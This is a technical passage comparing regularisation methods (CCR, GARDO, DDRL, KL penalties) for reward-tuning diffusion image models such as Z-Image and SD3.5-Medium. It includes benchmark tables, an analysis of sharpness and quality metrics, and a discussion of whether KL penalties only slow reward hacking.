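5. Set the target to x̂ + δ, treat it as fixed, and penalise the squared distance between x̂ and the target.

A coefficient λ weights this loss against the reward loss and the ordinary KL penalty. The extra reference passes happen only in training, so the finished model still needs one pass per sampling step.

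CCR adds noise a second time because tuning gradually changes what the model predicts. Measuring the contrast near the current prediction shows how guidance would improve the picture the model is now making, rather than the one it was given.

Because of step 5, CCR's target is always the same distance ahead of the estimate, so the model can never reach it and the loss has the same value however well training goes. Only the gradient of the loss matters, and it pushes along δ with constant strength. A distance penalty weakens as the model approaches its reference, but CCR keeps pushing until the reward, the KL penalty or the end of training stops it. This makes the choice of λ important and is a reason to check for overshooting.

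### Results on Z-Image

The comparison includes two other ways to restrain reward tuning. One of them, DDRL, pulls the model towards a set of images, here generated by Qwen-Image-2.

The other is the more selective KL penalty in *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025). It applies to only about 10% of images, those that rank much higher on the trained reward than on two other reward models, because their high scores are the least trustworthy. *GARDO* also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the tuned model whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold or enough steps have passed. Finally, it gives extra reward to good images that look unlike the others in their group.

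The table shows the runs trained on GenEval next to untuned Z-Image. MUSIQ is another learned quality score.

| Z-Image | Laplacian variance | DPG-Bench | MUSIQ | DeQA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no guidance | 1064 | 78.5 | 63.2 | 3.02 | 0.258 |
| Untuned, guidance setting 2 | 1192 | 84.7 | 67.7 | 3.50 | 0.558 |
| Untuned, guidance setting 5 | 1279 | 86.0 | 70.9 | 3.92 | 0.667 |
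| Tuned, KL 10⁻⁴ | 208 | 79.8 | 67.6 | 3.24 | 0.938 |
| Tuned, KL 10⁻² | 331 | 83.3 | 64.7 | 3.17 | 0.952 |
| Tuned, DDRL | 542 | 81.8 | 70.0 | 3.64 | 0.923 |
| Tuned, GARDO | 821 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 3.36 | 0.758 |
| Tuned, CCR | 841 | 83.1 | 74.7 | 4.33 | 0.960 |

CCR had the highest reward and the highest MUSIQ and DeQA scores. Under the other three rewards, its DeQA score was also the best of the tuned models, at 4.35 to 4.46, but its reward there was 1% to 3% lower than with the default KL penalty. CCR's images scored higher on quality than the guided original's, but they matched detailed prompts less well under every reward except the mixture.

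GARDO did far better in tests by its developers, He and colleagues. On SD3.5-Medium, it matched the GenEval score of training with no penalty (0.95) and scored higher on HPSv3 (9.27 against 6.73) and on a measure of diversity (24.95 against 15.6). Methods often perform worse when another team applies them to a new model, and GARDO's settings may not have suited Z-Image. Its low score of 0.758 on the trained reward suggests that something went wrong in the transfer, so this comparison is weak evidence about selective penalties in general.

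Zheng and colleagues also compared CCR with the guided model described earlier, whose null branch they had trained as well. On GenEval, guidance improved clarity and alignment somewhat, but the results were generally weaker than CCR's. They report using guidance during training too. If that includes the rollouts, the guided model was at a disadvantage, because DiffusionNFT's update is wrong for guided samples without the correction Liu and colleagues introduced in GuidanceNFT.

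A further variant applied the reference contrast directly at the original noisy image, skipping the second round of noise. This form of guidance distillation raised MUSIQ to 73.1, close to CCR's 74.7, and α to 0.606, about twice CCR's 0.301, but the balance between reward and quality was worse. The paper concludes that the push works better when it adapts to the current model, and that imitating guidance more closely is not the aim.

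### Sharper than the guided original

Under the other rewards, CCR's images were much sharper than anything the original model produced:

| Trained reward | Laplacian variance, default KL | Laplacian variance, CCR | Final α, default KL | Final α, CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 208 | 841 | −0.173 | 0.301 |
| PickScore | 229 | 1374 | −0.175 | 0.209 |
| HPSv2.1 | 928 | 1919 | −0.303 | 0.124 |
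| Mixture | 755 | 2063 | −0.172 | 0.133 |

The highest Laplacian variance, 2063, is 61% above the guided original's 1279. If guidance supplies the quality that CCR is meant to keep, sharpness should end up near the guided level. Laplacian variance has no ideal value, and it rises with noise, harsh texture and the excessive contrast that strong guidance produces, as well as with crisp edges. Untuned, unguided Z-Image has a Laplacian variance of 1064 but scores only 3.02 on DeQA.

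The other quality scores may share this weakness. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) warns that learned metrics that judge an image without comparing it to a clean original often favour fine detail, even when it comes from oversharpening or cluttered texture. It names MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA as examples, and CCR's evaluation uses all three.

Prompt alignment helps test whether the gains come only from sharpening, because sharpening an image doesn't add a missing object. Compared with the heavier KL penalty, CCR raised DPG-Bench by 3.1 points under PickScore, 2.5 under HPSv2.1 and 1.1 under the mixture, so sharpening can't account for the whole improvement. Under GenEval there was no gain (83.1 against 83.3), and CCR's entire quality advantage came from metrics that sharpening might inflate. Human ratings would settle how much of the improvement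 is real, but the published evaluation relies on automatic metrics and sample images.

Setting λ too high does cause damage. Under the mixed reward, doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 cut the DPG-Bench score from 86.8 to 76.2, well below the default run's 85.8. The drop is consistent with a push that doesn't fade.

### How much the projection explains

With the default KL penalty, α fell during training on Z-Image and ended below zero under all four rewards, while CCR made it positive. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as standard training losing the structure that guidance depends on. But α is 0 by definition in the unguided original, so a model trained without guidance has no such structure in its conditional branch to lose. A fall in α to −0.173 lowers the equivalent guidance scale from 1 to 0.83, and both values are much further from normal guidance than from each other.

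CCR's final coefficients are also small. An α of 0.301 corresponds to guidance at w = 1.3, which by itself could hardly raise DeQA above the score of the original model with strong guidance. If CCR's learned change is also about 2.8 times as long as g, it would still lie at about 84 degrees to the guidance direction. The measurement may understate CCR's effect because it uses the original model's images, whereas CCR pushes near the tuned model's own predictions.

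Quality also does not follow α from one run to another. Among the default runs, the one trained on HPSv2.1 had the most negative α but the best sharpness, MUSIQ and DeQA, probably because its reward favours those qualities. Among the CCR runs, the one with the highest α had the lowest sharpness. With a small λ of 0.03, CCR raised DPG-Bench under HPSv2.1 from 80.4 to 85.1 while α stayed just below zero. When alignment collapsed at λ = 0.10, α rose from 0.133 to 0.237.

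Zheng and colleagues call the coefficient a diagnostic and advise against maximising it. They acknowledge that their argument for it assumes, without proof, that quality improves along g, and they add that different qualities may improve in somewhat different directions. Suppose clarity improves fastest 40 degrees to one side of g and alignment 30 degrees to the other. Both then improve only if the change lies within 60 degrees of g on clarity's side or within 50 degrees on alignment's side. A change at 84 degrees would fall outside that range, so this account doesn't easily explain CCR's success either.

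The effect also depends on the base model. On Qwen-Image, default training on GenEval raised the reward from 0.677 to 0.947 but lowered sharpness from 242 to 169 and MUSIQ from 68.2 to 66.0. With CCR, sharpness was 744, MUSIQ was 72.3 and the reward was 0.933. On SD3.5-Medium, α stayed positive throughout ordinary training, and CCR helped less. This is consistent with the idea that a positive α is healthy, but three models from one research group are a small sample. Why the same algorithm moves SD3.5-Medium towards guidance and Z-Image away from it is unknown.

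### A distance penalty with a better reference

Size and direction are easier to reconcile when the reference is guided. In the earlier formula for the squared distance from a guided reference, the middle term equals −2(w − 1)·α·‖g‖², where α is the projection coefficient. For a change of a given length, the penalty is therefore smaller when more of the change lies along g. A plain distance penalty can thus encourage change along g if it is measured from the guided reference. Unlike CCR, it stops encouraging further change at a definite point, where the model matches the guided original.

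Zhu and colleagues use such a penalty on SD3.5-Medium, scaled by each image's reward so that poor images are freer to change. They compared their method with DiffusionNFT after training on text rendering:

| SD3.5-Medium | Text rendering | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with guidance | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.279 |
| DiffusionNFT, no guidance | 0.97 | −0.81 | 0.196 |
| Zhu and colleagues, no guidance | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.281 |

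Their model kept the guided original's scores on both preference metrics but lost 0.05 in text accuracy. The two methods also differ in their reward losses, so the result can't be attributed to the reference alone. But when Zhu and colleagues varied only the strength of the penalty, a heavier one slowed training and typically gave better-looking images. On Z-Image, by contrast, a heavier penalty towards an unguided reference had lowered learned quality scores.

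Running this penalty on Z-Image at several strengths, alongside CCR, would distinguish between the two explanations. If the penalty matched CCR, a weak reference would explain why the KL sweep failed. If CCR still performed better, the case for steering the direction separately would be stronger.

### Whether a KL penalty only slows training

The value of limiting the size of the change also depends on whether a penalty alters where training goes or only how fast it gets there. Liang and colleagues saw similar reward hacking at similar rewards with and without a KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty only slows training. If so, stopping an unpenalised run early would have much the same effect.

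Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, have evidence against this from both GenEval and text rendering. In text rendering, accuracy was almost the same with the divergence penalty (0.92) as without it (0.93), but the DeQA score was 4.06 with the penalty and 3.66 without. They chose the penalty's coefficient to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, and they acknowledge that training takes longer with the penalty and that some prompts still show reward hacking.

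The two teams' reference models may explain part of the disagreement, but both findings can also be right if the harm arises in different ways. Suppose tuning makes images blurrier by accident, and blur has no effect on the reward. A light penalty then removes the blur with almost no loss of reward, whereas stopping early removes some of the blur and some of the useful learning together. Now suppose a blank background makes objects easier for the reward model to detect. The harmful change then raises the reward, so the penalty can't remove it without lowering the reward. Liang and colleagues describe hacking of this second kind, but their evidence is a visual comparison, while Liu and colleagues give scores at matched rewards.

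Answering this question requires comparing models at equal reward, but many comparisons match the number of training steps instead. After 2,000 training steps on GenEval, He and colleagues measured an HPSv3 score of 10.17 with a KL penalty and 6.91 without, but the penalised model scored only 0.81 on GenEval, against 0.94 for the unpenalised one. An earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run, taken when it also scored 0.81 on GenEval, might have had an equally high HPSv3 score.

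*iADD* (2026) uses the better design, comparing diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. A DPOK-style KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but it did not match the paper's own method, which has no KL term. Limiting the size of the change can evidently help, although other changes to training may achieve more.
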